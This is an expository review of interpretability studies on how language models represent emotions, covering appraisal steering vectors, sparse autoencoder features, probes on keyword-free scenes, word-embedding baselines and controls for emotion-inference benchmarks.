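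The researchers conclude that early layers encode the emotional tone of individual words and later layers combine it with the context. Word matching can't easily explain the Tylenol result, because the only emotional words in the prompt are cheerful and only a digit changes. Situation association could explain it, however, since an overdose is a familiar kind of danger. The "terrified" signal doesn't describe the user, who feels fine, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. The result shows that context changes the emotional signal, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model can work out what a person feels from what that person wants.

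### Changing an appraisal inside the model

Tak and colleagues looked for appraisals more directly, using the ratings that crowd-enVENT's writers had given their own events. For each appraisal a, the researchers trained a probe that predicts the rating from the activations:

r̂ₐ = vₐᵀx + bₐ

The weights vₐ form an appraisal vector, the direction in which the activations change as the predicted rating rises. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes predicted the ratings poorly in the early layers and much better from the middle layers onwards.

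Adding such a vector to the activations should make the model treat the event as, say, more pleasant. But appraisals overlap. If events caused by other people are mostly unpleasant in the corpus, the vector for another person's responsibility will also point towards unpleasantness. The researchers therefore removed the part of each vector that the other appraisal vectors could account for:

zₐ = (I − P₋ₐ)vₐ, where P₋ₐ = V₋ₐ(V₋ₐᵀV₋ₐ)⁻¹V₋ₐᵀ

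V₋ₐ is a table whose columns are all the other appraisal vectors, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. P₋ₐ picks out the part of vₐ that lies in the directions of the others. They then scaled the remainder to length 1 and added it to the activations with a chosen strength β:

x ← x + β zₐ / ‖zₐ‖

In an invented example with only two activations, the vector for pleasantness is (1, 0) and the vector for another person's responsibility is (−0.6, 0.8). The part of the responsibility vector that lies in the direction of pleasantness is (−0.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. Adding this new vector with a strength of 2 changes activations of (0.5, 0.1) to (0.5, 2.1). The first number stays the same, so the model should rate the other person as more responsible but the event as no less pleasant.

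Tak and colleagues made such changes in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B and counted how its answers shifted across all the texts. They use "other-agency" to mean the degree to which another person caused the event.

| Change | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|
| Other-agency up | More anger |
| Other-agency down | More guilt |
| Pleasantness up | More joy and pride |
| Pleasantness down | More sadness, guilt and anger |
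| Pleasantness up and other-agency down | More pride, and no joy |
| Pleasantness down and other-agency down | More guilt and fear, and no anger |

Appraisal theory predicts most of these shifts, such as from anger to guilt when responsibility moves from someone else to oneself. The same changes produced implausible shifts in early layers and had little effect in late ones. The researchers suggest that the middle layers overwrite changes made in earlier layers, and that by the last layers the directions for appraisals and emotions have become unrelated.

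### Are these directions really appraisals?

If a model combined judgements about pleasantness and responsibility to infer an emotion, changing one judgement should change the inferred emotion in this way, so the results fit appraisal-based inference. Tak and colleagues warn, however, that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions, or that the emotions may influence the appraisals instead.

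Angry writers in crowd-enVENT usually rated another person as responsible, and guilty writers usually didn't. A probe could therefore predict responsibility quite well by detecting anger and guilt, and its vector would then point from guilt towards anger. Adding that vector would produce more anger answers even if the model had no separate representation of responsibility. The researchers removed the other appraisal vectors, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because they didn't remove the emotion vectors. In a separate experiment, adding an emotion's own vector also shifted the answers towards that emotion from about layer 9 onwards.

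One remedy is to derive the vector from pairs of texts that differ only in the appraisal. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, did this for jealousy of someone more successful. According to the psychologists they follow, this jealousy depends mainly on whether the other person did better and whether the activity matters to the jealous person's sense of who they are. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next singer either amazes the audience or forgets the words. For each factor, the researchers averaged the difference in activations over 200 such pairs and isolated the vector with the same formula as Tak and colleagues. As a control, they did the same for the day of the week (Tuesday or Thursday), which should have nothing to do with jealousy.

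They then changed these vectors in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models while the models rated jealousy in new stories without explicit emotional cues. The ratings rose when either factor was raised and fell when it was lowered, while changing the weekday vector had little effect. The effects were strongest in the middle to late layers.

This is better evidence than the crowd-enVENT vectors provide, but the same doubt remains in a weaker form. Readers expect envy when a rival succeeds, so the difference between the paired texts may include the emotion itself. The weekday control can't detect this because neither day suggests an emotion. Shou and Guan also conclude that the models treat the other person's success as the trigger and personal importance as a multiplier, as people do. But their regression adds the two factors and has no term for their product, so it can't show whether the effect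 of a rival's success depends on personal importance.

### Why disgust is harder than fear

Vectors based on labels find only what the researchers were looking for. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. It is useful because a model represents more concepts than it has numbers in its hidden state, so each number takes part in many unrelated concepts. The autoencoder works in two steps:

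z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the hidden state h into a longer list of feature activations z, in which the function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the hidden state from those features. Training reduces this quantity:

‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

The left-hand term measures how far the rebuilt state is from the original. The right-hand term adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. For Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoders convert 2,304 numbers into about 16,000 features, of which only a few are active for any token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

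In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, revised in October 2026, Shu and colleagues used autoencoders that others had already trained for seven Gemma and Llama models. They combined 9,870 texts from four collections, including crowd-enVENT, all with emotions reported by the writers themselves. To find the features that matter for each of six emotions, they worked in four steps:

1. They kept the features that were most active on texts with that emotion.
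2. They set each of these to zero and measured how much the model's score for the emotion word changed.
3. They dropped features that affected all six emotions about equally.
4. They removed the strongest remaining features together, a few more each time, and stopped when removing more made no further difference.

On average, about 250 features per model were left. The table shows how many belonged to each emotion, how much the emotion's score changed when the researchers removed one of them, and how well the models recognised the emotion:

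| Emotion | Features | Average effect of one feature | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 34 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Surprise | 34 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Anger | 40 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Joy | 56 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Sadness | 56 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Disgust | 72 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Fear and surprise depend on a few strong features, while disgust depends on many weak ones. Disgust and anger shared 12% of the features selected for either emotion, the highest overlap of any pair. Their features also tended to be active on the same texts (correlation 0.48). When the researchers copied disgust features from one text into another, the model's answer often changed to anger instead of disgust.

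Shu and colleagues conclude that these differences explain why models recognise some emotions poorly. The table only partly supports this. Sadness is almost as diffuse as disgust, yet the models recognise it well, and surprise is as concentrated as fear but has the lowest F1. So how concentrated the features are can't be what determines a model's performance. Overlap with a stronger neighbour is a better explanation for disgust, and Shu and colleagues give a similar one for surprise, whose features are often active alongside those for joy.

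The overlap between anger and disgust may also come from people. In the 2018 competition with masked tweets, human participants also tended to answer anger when the deleted word was a disgust word. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer who reports disgust may be angry too. In some of the models, the disgust features fell into two groups, one for things like spoiled food and one for people's bad behaviour, where we would expect anger as well.

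The features had more influence in later layers. In Gemma 2 9B, removing an emotion's earliest features changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers, while removing them in the final layers changed up to about 80%. This can still fit with Tak and colleagues' finding that the judgement is complete by the middle layers, because later layers can make up for a loss there, but no layers remain to make up for a loss at the end. When Shu and colleagues removed features in one layer and restored the next layer's features to their normal values, the emotion's score recovered by 76% on average for sadness and 91% for fear. The signal therefore seems to pass from layer to layer, so it makes more sense to ask where it enters and how it grows than to look for a single place where the judgement forms.

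The researchers then learned a multiplier for each selected feature from 400 labelled examples per emotion. Scaling the features this way raised the average F1 from 0.42 to 0.68 for disgust and from 0.32 to 0.47 for surprise, and the macro F1 from 0.60 to 0.70. The models evidently had information about disgust that they were underweighting. Some of the gain probably comes from learning how these collections use the labels, because the macro F1 rose by only about 0.05 on two other collections.

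To check whether the features only detect telling words, Shu and colleagues removed every text that contained a word or pair of words closely tied to one label. They also balanced the emotions, which left 1,332 texts. On these, the unadjusted models had a macro F1 of 0.54, and the same multipliers raised it to 0.65. The models can therefore do much of the task without the most obvious words, but the result could still come from associations between situations and emotions.

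## Do a model's internal emotion signals survive without emotion words?

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the scene with the urn and the untouched plate as one of 96 for *Whether, Not Which* (March 2026). The scenes contain no emotion words, unlike the texts in earlier studies of models' internals, including the one by Tak and colleagues. If a model's emotion signals came only from such words, they should vanish when it reads these scenes.

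Keeman used four sets of texts:

| Texts | Number | Source | Emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword-rich texts | 80 (10 per emotion) | The crowd-enVENT corpus | Yes |
| Keyword-free scenes | 96 (12 per emotion) | Keeman | No |
| Neutral scenes on the same topics | 96 | Keeman | No |
| Vivid neutral descriptions | 24 | Keeman | No |

The eight emotions are rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each appears in three topics, with four scenes per topic. The topics for grief, for instance, are a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship.

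Keeman ran the texts through Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, small open models from 2024. Each has a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a tuned version, which was also trained to follow instructions. The prompts followed the format of Tak and colleagues' study, with two worked examples before each text.

The worked examples contained emotion words, which could have influenced how a model processed the scene after them. Keeman checked this by leaving them out for one model, the tuned Llama 3.2 1B, and the probes scored at least as well as before.

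### Detecting emotion and naming it

Keeman trained two kinds of probe at each layer. One told emotional scenes from neutral ones, and the other chose among the eight emotions. The table gives AUROC at the best layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation:

| Model | Emotional or neutral, no emotion words | Which emotion, with emotion words | Which emotion, without emotion words | Drop |
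|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.1% |

The probes separated emotional from neutral scenes almost perfectly in every model, and reached that level within the first 9 to 38% of the layers. They were slightly worse at identifying the emotion when the text had no emotion words, with the largest drop in the smallest models.

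Keeman concludes that models process emotion in two separable ways. "Affect reception" detects that something emotionally significant is happening, works early and doesn't need emotion words. "Emotion categorization" identifies which emotion it is, works later and benefits from emotion words. Keeman compares this, only as an analogy, to a neuroscience theory in which a fast, rough brain pathway flags an emotional stimulus before a slower one identifies it.

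Without emotion words, the probes in *Whether, Not Which* could still tell the emotions apart with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, so the split between detecting emotion and identifying which emotion it is was less sharp than the title suggests.

The base models did as well as the tuned ones, and slightly better at choosing the emotion in scenes without emotion words. The models therefore acquired these signals while learning to predict text, before assistant training.

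### What the probe scores leave open

An AUROC near 1 does not mean that a probe labels nearly every scene correctly. AUROC compares different texts on their scores for one emotion, while accuracy depends on which emotion scores highest for one text. Suppose a probe gives these invented scores:

| Scene | Grief score | Terror score | Label the probe chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every grief scene | 6 | 7 | Terror |
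| Every terror scene | 2 | 9 | Terror |

A probe can have an AUROC of 1 for both grief and terror and still mislabel every grief scene. This happens when grief scenes always have higher grief scores than terror scenes do, and terror scenes always have higher terror scores than grief scenes do, but each grief scene scores higher for terror than for grief. Real probes are rarely this lopsided because training discourages it, but Keeman doesn't report how often the eight-way probes chose the right emotion.

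Keeman also gives the chance level for the eight-way AUROC as 12.5%, but it should be 0.5, since 12.5% is the chance level for accuracy with eight options. The drop from 0.999 to 0.933 in the tuned Llama 3.2 1B is therefore about 13% of the distance between perfect separation and guessing, which is somewhat larger than it looks.

We also can't attribute the whole drop to missing emotion words. The keyword-rich texts are people's accounts of events in their own lives, while Keeman's scenes are third-person stories of about 116 words by a single writer. The labels also match only loosely, since Keeman paired sadness in one set with grief in the other, and trust with admiration. Any of these differences could make the scenes harder to classify.

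On the other hand, Keeman's testing method may have made the scenes easier to classify. Keeman used five-fold cross-validation, training each probe on four-fifths of the texts and testing it on the rest. Each emotion has four scenes per topic, so a probe tested on a scene about grief after a death would usually have been trained on other scenes with the same emotion and topic. It could do well by learning what those scenes have in common. The paper doesn't describe testing a probe on scenes about a topic left out of its training set.

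A probe could also do well by picking up one writer's habits. In one of Keeman's rage scenes, papers lie scattered across a conference table after someone discovers a falsified report. In the one about the stolen college fund, the father has thrown the statements across the floor. If rage scenes often include scattered papers and grief scenes often include untouched food, a probe can learn those details. "Thrown" is also a behavioural cue, which reveals anger more directly than the theft does.

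No panel of readers checked that the scenes evoke the emotions Keeman intended, so the correct answers rest on Keeman's own judgment. A reader might think the father feels something closer to contempt or despair than rage. Keeman lists the lack of independent validation as a limitation.

Keeman writes that even a model with one billion weights can detect distress with near-perfect reliability when a crisis chatbot's user avoids emotion words, but the probe scores don't support this. The probe, not the model, picked out the emotional scenes, and it was trained on 192 polished scenes, half of them emotional. Real messages are shorter and messier, and most aren't emergencies. The study also doesn't test whether the model would use the signal in its reply.

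### Does the probe detect emotion or vivid writing?

Emotional scenes tend to be more vivid than scenes in which nothing happens, so a probe might separate them by style. To rule this out, Keeman wrote the 24 vivid neutral descriptions, which cover subjects such as watchmaking, cave formations and canal locks. They average 105 words and have as much sensory detail as the emotional scenes.

A probe trained on the emotional and neutral scenes gave these descriptions an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes. It classified none of the 24 as emotional, and the highest probability, 0.34, was for a description of a salt flat. In the earliest layer, the average was 0.32 and a few descriptions scored above 0.5, which Keeman attributes to words that also occur in emotional texts. These errors disappeared in later layers.

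This makes vivid writing an unlikely explanation, although Keeman reports the check for only one model, the tuned Llama 3.2 1B. The probe may instead be detecting that something important has happened, which usually goes with emotion but isn't the same thing. The vivid descriptions contain nobody with anything at stake, and the neutral scenes show people going about their routines. Only the emotional scenes have both people and an unusual event that matters to them. Keeman raises a similar doubt in *AIPsy-Affect*: a probe that responds to scenes of admiration or amazement might be detecting how interesting they are.

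### Do the two kinds of text share a signal?

Keeman also trained eight-way probes on one kind of text and tested them on the other. A probe that had learned only emotion words should be close to guessing on scenes that contain none:

| Model | Trained on keyword-rich texts, tested on keyword-free scenes | Trained on keyword-free scenes, tested on keyword-rich texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 0.809 | 0.924 |
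| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.943 | 0.958 |

All these scores are far above 0.5, so the activations for "I was devastated" and for the urn scene have something in common. These scores are probably the study's best evidence against word matching, because a probe trained on the scenes had no emotion words to learn from.

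The probes trained on keyword-free scenes transferred better in all six models. Keeman takes this to mean that scenes without emotion words produce a purer signal, while probes trained on keyword-rich texts learn to rely partly on the words. That is plausible, but some of the difference comes from the tests themselves, because emotion words make the keyword-rich texts easier for almost any probe to classify.

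A second analysis asked which texts have similar activations. Keeman used silhouette scores, which compare how close each text is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Keeman grouped the texts once by emotion and once by whether they were keyword-rich or keyword-free:

| Model | Grouped by emotion | Grouped by type of text |
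|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 0.040 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.038 | 0.133 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.089 | 0.072 |

In four of the six models, activations grouped more by type of text than by emotion. A grief scene was generally more like a rage scene than like a crowd-enVENT text about sadness. This is consistent with the probe results, since probes can find a weak pattern among stronger ones. All the scores are low, so neither grouping is clear-cut.

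The two exceptions don't follow a pattern. Keeman suggests that instruction tuning reorganises a model's activations by emotion, as it seems to in Llama 3 8B. But in Gemma 2 9B, only the base model's activations were organised by emotion.

Keeman's strongest test of whether topic explains the results was also inconclusive. It measured whether scenes about one emotion resemble each other across different topics. None of the 48 tests (eight emotions in six models) was significant after correction for the number of tests. Grief came closest to significance, in the tuned Llama 3 8B and the base Gemma 2 9B. With only 12 scenes per emotion, the tests had a 20 to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed, so the null result is weak evidence either way. Keeman estimates that the test needs about three times as many scenes, and later wrote a larger set partly for this reason.

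### What happens when a layer's output is removed?

To find out which layers the models need, Keeman set the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time to zero and measured how much worse the model became at naming the emotion. The table counts the layers whose removal lowered accuracy by more than 20%:

| Model | Attention layers, with emotion words | Attention layers, without | Feed-forward layers, with emotion words | Feed-forward layers, without |
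|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 1 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In Keeman's study, the smallest model needed most of its 16 layers when the text had no emotion words. Removing the attention output of layer 9 alone lowered its accuracy by 52.5% on keyword-rich texts and 91.7% on keyword-free scenes. Layer 9 is also one of the layers where Tak and colleagues could transfer an emotion by copying attention outputs.

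Keeman suggests that emotion words give the small model a shortcut, and that without them it has to combine information across nearly all its layers. The larger models lost little when any one layer failed, which Keeman attributes to redundancy.

The small model's answers about keyword-free scenes may be less certain. If "grief" scores only slightly higher than "terror", almost any disturbance can change the answer, even one in a layer with no special role in emotion. The counts would then measure how easily the answers change rather than where the model works them out.

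The paper also reports these drops without giving the accuracy before the change. A 91.7% drop could mean the model lost 88 of 96 correct answers, or 11 of 12. If it named only a dozen scenes correctly at first, losing three would be enough to make a layer count as critical. Tak and colleagues found that models of this kind matched the writer's label only about 40% of the time or somewhat more, so the accuracy before the change could have been low.

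### Which emotion does a patch transfer?

Keeman's main causal evidence for two separate processes comes from activation patching. Keeman copied activations from keyword-rich texts into the model's run on keyword-free scenes, and reports two results for each of three models:

- When both texts had the same emotion, such as grief and grief, the patch succeeded in 87.5% of cases.
- When the emotions differed, as when activations from a rage text replaced those for a grief scene, it succeeded in 100% of cases.

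Patches from a different emotion did better. Keeman takes this to suggest that the copied activations signal only that the text is emotionally important, without specifying an emotion. On this account, the model then works out the right emotion from the scene.

This conclusion depends on what counts as a successful patch. Keeman defines success as a shift in the model's answer towards the emotion of the source text, which the activations were copied from. By that definition, a successful patch from rage to grief made the model's answer more like "rage". The copied activations would then have carried a specific emotion, which is the opposite of what Keeman concludes. Keeman's conclusion would follow only if success meant that the model answered "grief", the correct emotion for the scene. The same-emotion patches can't distinguish between these definitions because the source text and the scene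 have the same correct answer.

If Keeman used the stated definition of success, the result is unsurprising. The different-emotion patches worked best at layer 26 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 26 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Tak and colleagues, who did use that definition, also found that copying whole hidden states usually transferred the source's emotion from about the middle layers onwards.

The samples are also tiny. At the best layer, 7 of 8 same-emotion pairs succeeded, compared with 17 of 17 different-emotion pairs, so the two rates differ by a single failure. If one failure fell at random among the 25 pairs, it would land in the same-emotion group 32% of the time. Counting which emotion the model named after each different-emotion patch would show which reading is right.

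### Attention to emotional words

Tak and colleagues reported that, from layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B onward, the last token attends to emotionally important words. Keeman, whose study included the same model, reports that the last token attends mostly to the marker that opens the text, to punctuation, to the labels "joy" and "sadness" in the worked examples, and to the word "emotions" in the prompt. The pattern was the same whether or not the text contained emotion words, so Keeman concludes that attention does not explain why the two kinds of text differ.

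The findings can be reconciled, because a model can give most of its attention to structural tokens and still favour emotional words over the other words in a text. Bollepally and colleagues observed this in Llama 3.2 3B. One of Keeman's own charts also suggests this, showing that attention to emotion words differed between the two kinds of text mainly in the middle and later layers, including layers 6 to 12 of Llama 3.2 1B.

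Attention may still play a part when attention weights are similar, because the weights record only where information comes from, and the information itself can differ. For example, "untouched" may contribute something different to the next token's activations when it follows "plate" than when it follows "snow". Keeman's knockout results suggest that attention is important in the smallest model, where removing it in most layers seriously worsened results on the keyword-free scenes.

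### One process or two?

A simpler explanation for the difference between detecting emotion and naming it is that detecting it is easier. In a blurred photograph, we can often tell that there's a dog but not which breed, because identifying the breed takes more detail. Similarly, if a single emotion signal became a little weaker without emotion words, the eight-way score would fall while the two-way score stayed at its ceiling.

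Neuropsychologists face the same problem when a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another, since the spared ability may just be easier. They look for a double dissociation, a second injury with the reverse effect, because a difference in difficulty can't produce both. The equivalent here would be a change that stops a model from detecting that a scene is emotional but leaves it able to tell grief scenes from rage scenes. Keeman reports no such change. The finding that detection works in earlier layers doesn't settle whether the two abilities are separate or detection is just easier, because an easier distinction should also become readable sooner.

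Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* further supports the split with results from a small classifier that other researchers had fine-tuned on emotional texts. The classifier gave keyword-free scenes an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, against 0.24 for matched neutral scenes. But it named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the keyword-free scenes, compared with 82.5% of keyword-rich texts.

The classifier's score of 5.2% is below the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven labels, so missing information alone can't explain it. Keeman reports that the classifier leaned towards "disgust" for most of the emotions. Its labels also match Keeman's poorly, with no equivalent of admiration or vigilance. The language models' own activations did distinguish the emotions well, so the low score reflects the classifier's limitations more than a lack of emotion in the text.

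Keido Labs, Keeman's research group, lists an ongoing follow-up study called "Orthogonal Subspaces", with the stated finding that detection and categorisation occupy perpendicular directions in the residual stream. That would be compatible with two processes but wouldn't establish them. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also arise from a single arrangement of points. If the eight emotions were spread evenly around a horizontal circle, with neutral text at a point directly below the centre, the direction from neutral to emotional would be perpendicular to every difference between emotions.

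An intervention would be more convincing, and the group also plans to release a version of Gemma with its emotion-detecting activity suppressed. If that model could no longer tell emotional scenes from neutral ones but could still tell grief from rage, the two abilities would be separate in the sense Keeman proposes.

### Has Keeman falsified word matching?

Keeman writes that the results falsify "the keyword-spotting hypothesis", the view that emotion signals in models only detect words. The evidence against this view is good if it means that a model needs emotion words to register emotion. Probes detected emotion in text without such words in all six models, and probes trained on one kind of text, with or without emotion words, worked on the other. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model (2026)* is consistent with this. It rebuilt another study's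 emotion vectors in an open Gemma model and found that they responded to emotional passages and that the token that activated them most was seldom the emotion word.

But other words can also reveal an emotion, and Keeman's checks were not designed to measure how much. Keeman checked the scenes for telling words against lists of 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions and about 70 words with a positive or negative tone. Most of the scenes contained no emotion word from the lists, but such lists miss words like "urn", "withdrawal" and "signature", any of which may help a classifier.

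*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tests how much can be learned from vocabulary alone, without a language model. It uses static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "urn" and "funeral", get similar numbers. Barenholtz averaged the numbers for all the words in a story. This ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same average.

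The test used 709 stories about 12 emotions. Qwen2.5 7B had written them under instructions never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym, and filters removed texts that broke the rule. The stories imitate those that Sofroniew and colleagues used to find emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barenholtz trained the classifiers on some topics and tested them on others:

| Information the classifier used | AUROC | Accuracy |
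|---|---|---|
| Averaged words of the training stories | 0.84 to 0.88 | 41 to 51% |
| Only the fixed numbers for each emotion's name | 0.75 to 0.80 | 28 to 33% |
| None (guessing) | 0.50 | 8% |

Word averages therefore identified the emotion about five times as often as guessing would, although no story named it. The table also shows that AUROC and accuracy can differ widely, as an AUROC of 0.88 went with an accuracy of only about 50%.

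Barenholtz then tried comments from GoEmotions. About a quarter of them contained any of 244 emotion words and related forms, and removing these comments lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01. Most of the useful information was evidently in words outside that list.

A further experiment by Barenholtz is closer to Keeman's comparison of emotional and neutral scenes. It used sentences describing pain, such as a knife slicing a finger, and control sentences with no pain. Counting keywords separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.73, word averages with 0.85 to 0.88, and the activations of 25 language models with 0.91 to 1.00. Word averages closed about half of the gap between the keyword count and the models. A keyword count, the baseline in *Whether, Not Which*, can therefore greatly underestimate how much information vocabulary alone provides.

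Barenholtz did not test word averages on Keeman's scenes, and nobody else seems to have done so. The scenes' emotional and neutral versions share many words, so a word average might not separate them, but words like "died" and "violations" might be enough for it to do so. Keeman's probes had higher AUROCs than the word averages had on the 12 emotions, but the two studies used different texts, and Barenholtz tested on unseen topics. Word averages also can't explain everything that others have found, since they could hardly distinguish the two Tylenol prompts of Sofroniew and colleagues, which differ in a single digit.

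Keeman's work appears to have no independent replication yet, so these doubts rest on related experiments. One of them suggests that what a probe calls an emotion may be a setting. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features from a Llama model and looked for those most active on particular emotions. The researchers then checked which words each feature made the model more likely to write:

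| Emotion that the feature seemed to represent | Words that it promoted |
|---|---|
| Boredom | wait, waiting, patience |
| Excitement | festival, concert, music, camping |
| Confusion | street, city, sidewalk |

These features responded to texts about boredom and excitement because bored people often wait and excited people often go to festivals. They respond to typical situations without representing a feeling, and a probe on scenes without emotion words could easily pick up features like these.

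In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) makes a general version of this argument about the emotion vectors in Claude models. Because researchers choose the emotions in advance, the method will find any direction that correlates with them. People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction that represents "someone with no options left" can look like one that represents desperation. Peiris is mainly concerned with what drives the models' own behaviour, but the point applies equally to probes that read a character's emotion.

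Situation association is therefore the explanation that Keeman's study most clearly fails to rule out. A model could tell the grief scene from its neutral version just by linking an urn with bereavement, without representing what the dead man meant to the woman at the table.

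## How can an experiment tell word matching from inference?

A model can link an urn with grief even when a scene contains no emotion words, so an experiment on inference has to control for more than emotion words. Keeman's AIPsy-Affect, released in April 2026, includes several of the necessary controls. Its 480 items are 192 emotional scenes, a neutral version of each, 48 scenes with milder emotion, and 48 vivid descriptions with no emotion. It has no labels chosen by a majority of readers and no reworded copies of the items.

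Each control rules out one explanation for a correct answer and leaves others open:

| Design choice | Explanation it rules out | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Remove emotion words | The model matched a word that names the emotion | Other words, such as "died", reveal it |
| Add a matched neutral version | The model responded to the characters, setting or length | The event has a usual emotion |
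| Add vivid texts without emotion | The model responded to detailed writing | The model noticed that something important happened to somebody |
| Spread each emotion over several topics | The model inferred the emotion from the topic | The same type of event recurs across topics |
| Use the majority answer of human readers | The "correct" label is one that only the writer would choose | People and models share the same associations |
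| Paraphrase the items | The model remembered the exact text | The model remembered the plot |

### Removing words and matching scenes

Keeman's rule for removing words covers more than the names of emotions. A scene meant to evoke rage can't contain "furious", a related form such as "fury", or a phrase such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked the scenes against a word list based on the NRC lexicon, then used VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a text is from its words, to find emotional adjectives the list had missed.

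Some wording can still suggest an emotion. Keeman considers loathing the riskiest category because its scenes use dehumanising language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", which a model may have learned to associate with disgust.

The matched versions keep the people and objects and change what happened. These are the main differences between the two versions of the college fund scene:

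| Detail | Emotional version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| The papers | The father has thrown them across the floor | The father has sorted them on the table |
| The fund | Empty | Up four percent in the quarter |
| The brother's part | He signed six withdrawals over nine months, each just too small to be reported | He co-signed the account, which received six automatic deposits over nine months |
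| The latest transaction | It came in the week he advised the father to save more | It came in the week they met for dinner |
| The phone | The father picks it up, puts it down and picks it up again | The father picks it up to check the account, then returns to his spreadsheet |

The versions have 82 and 81 words and describe the same family and fund, so none of these can explain a different answer. But the versions differ in both the father's behaviour and what the statement shows. To test inference from the situation alone, an experimenter should keep his behaviour the same and change only the statement's contents.

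### Separating emotion from vividness and topic

The 48 vivid descriptions cover subjects such as a lathe cutting brass and a ship navigating coastal waters. Like the 24 descriptions in Keeman's earlier study, they contain nobody with anything at stake, so scenes with people and an unusual event but little emotion would be a useful addition. For example, a surveyor might find a boundary stone two metres from its place on the map, and two neighbours might sign a corrected plan.

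The milder scenes test whether a signal grows with the strength of the emotion. Keeman expects a signal that detects emotion to grow, and a signal that identifies which emotion it is to stay about the same. These scenes cover only three of the six topics and have no neutral versions, so they allow fewer comparisons than the main set.

Each of the six topics contains four scenes for each of the eight emotions, so someone who knew only the topic would guess the emotion correctly 12.5% of the time. For a stricter test of probes, an experimenter can train a probe on five topics and test it on the 32 scenes about the sixth.

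Another way to limit what a model can learn from the topic is to put two people with different feelings in the same scene, as *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* does. The best classifier trained on single comments, ModernBERT-large, had a macro F1 of 0.80 on GoEmotions comments with the same ten emotions but only 0.29 on the two-person scenes. Bommana and colleagues attribute the drop to the need to work out who feels what. But the scenes also lack emotion words and are stories rather than Reddit comments, which may also have contributed.

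If the experiment offered all ten emotions for both people, instead of five pleasant or five unpleasant ones, the model would also have to work out who is pleased.

### Labels from readers and new wording

Keeman alone chose the labels in AIPsy-Affect. A label chosen by a majority of readers is a better standard, and the size of the majority shows how clear the scene is. Gandhi and colleagues collected about 20 answers per question, which is enough to find a clear favourite but not to measure its popularity precisely. If 12 of 20 readers choose rage, the share among readers in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

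*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) also warns against assuming that people find a test easy. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Several models correctly predicted that Sam, who can't see inside, would expect chocolate. When the story made the bag transparent, the models still gave that answer. A later experiment found that people also did worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models. Many researchers had assumed that no person would make the models' mistake.

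Paraphrasing test items helps detect memorization. Hu and colleagues use "training away" to describe developers training a model on test items it failed, which raises its score without changing its method. AIPsy-Affect is free to download, so future models may well train on it. Earlier research reviewed in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that even minor formatting changes can drastically affect a model's accuracy. An experimenter can therefore write several versions of each item and check whether the score drops on the new wording.

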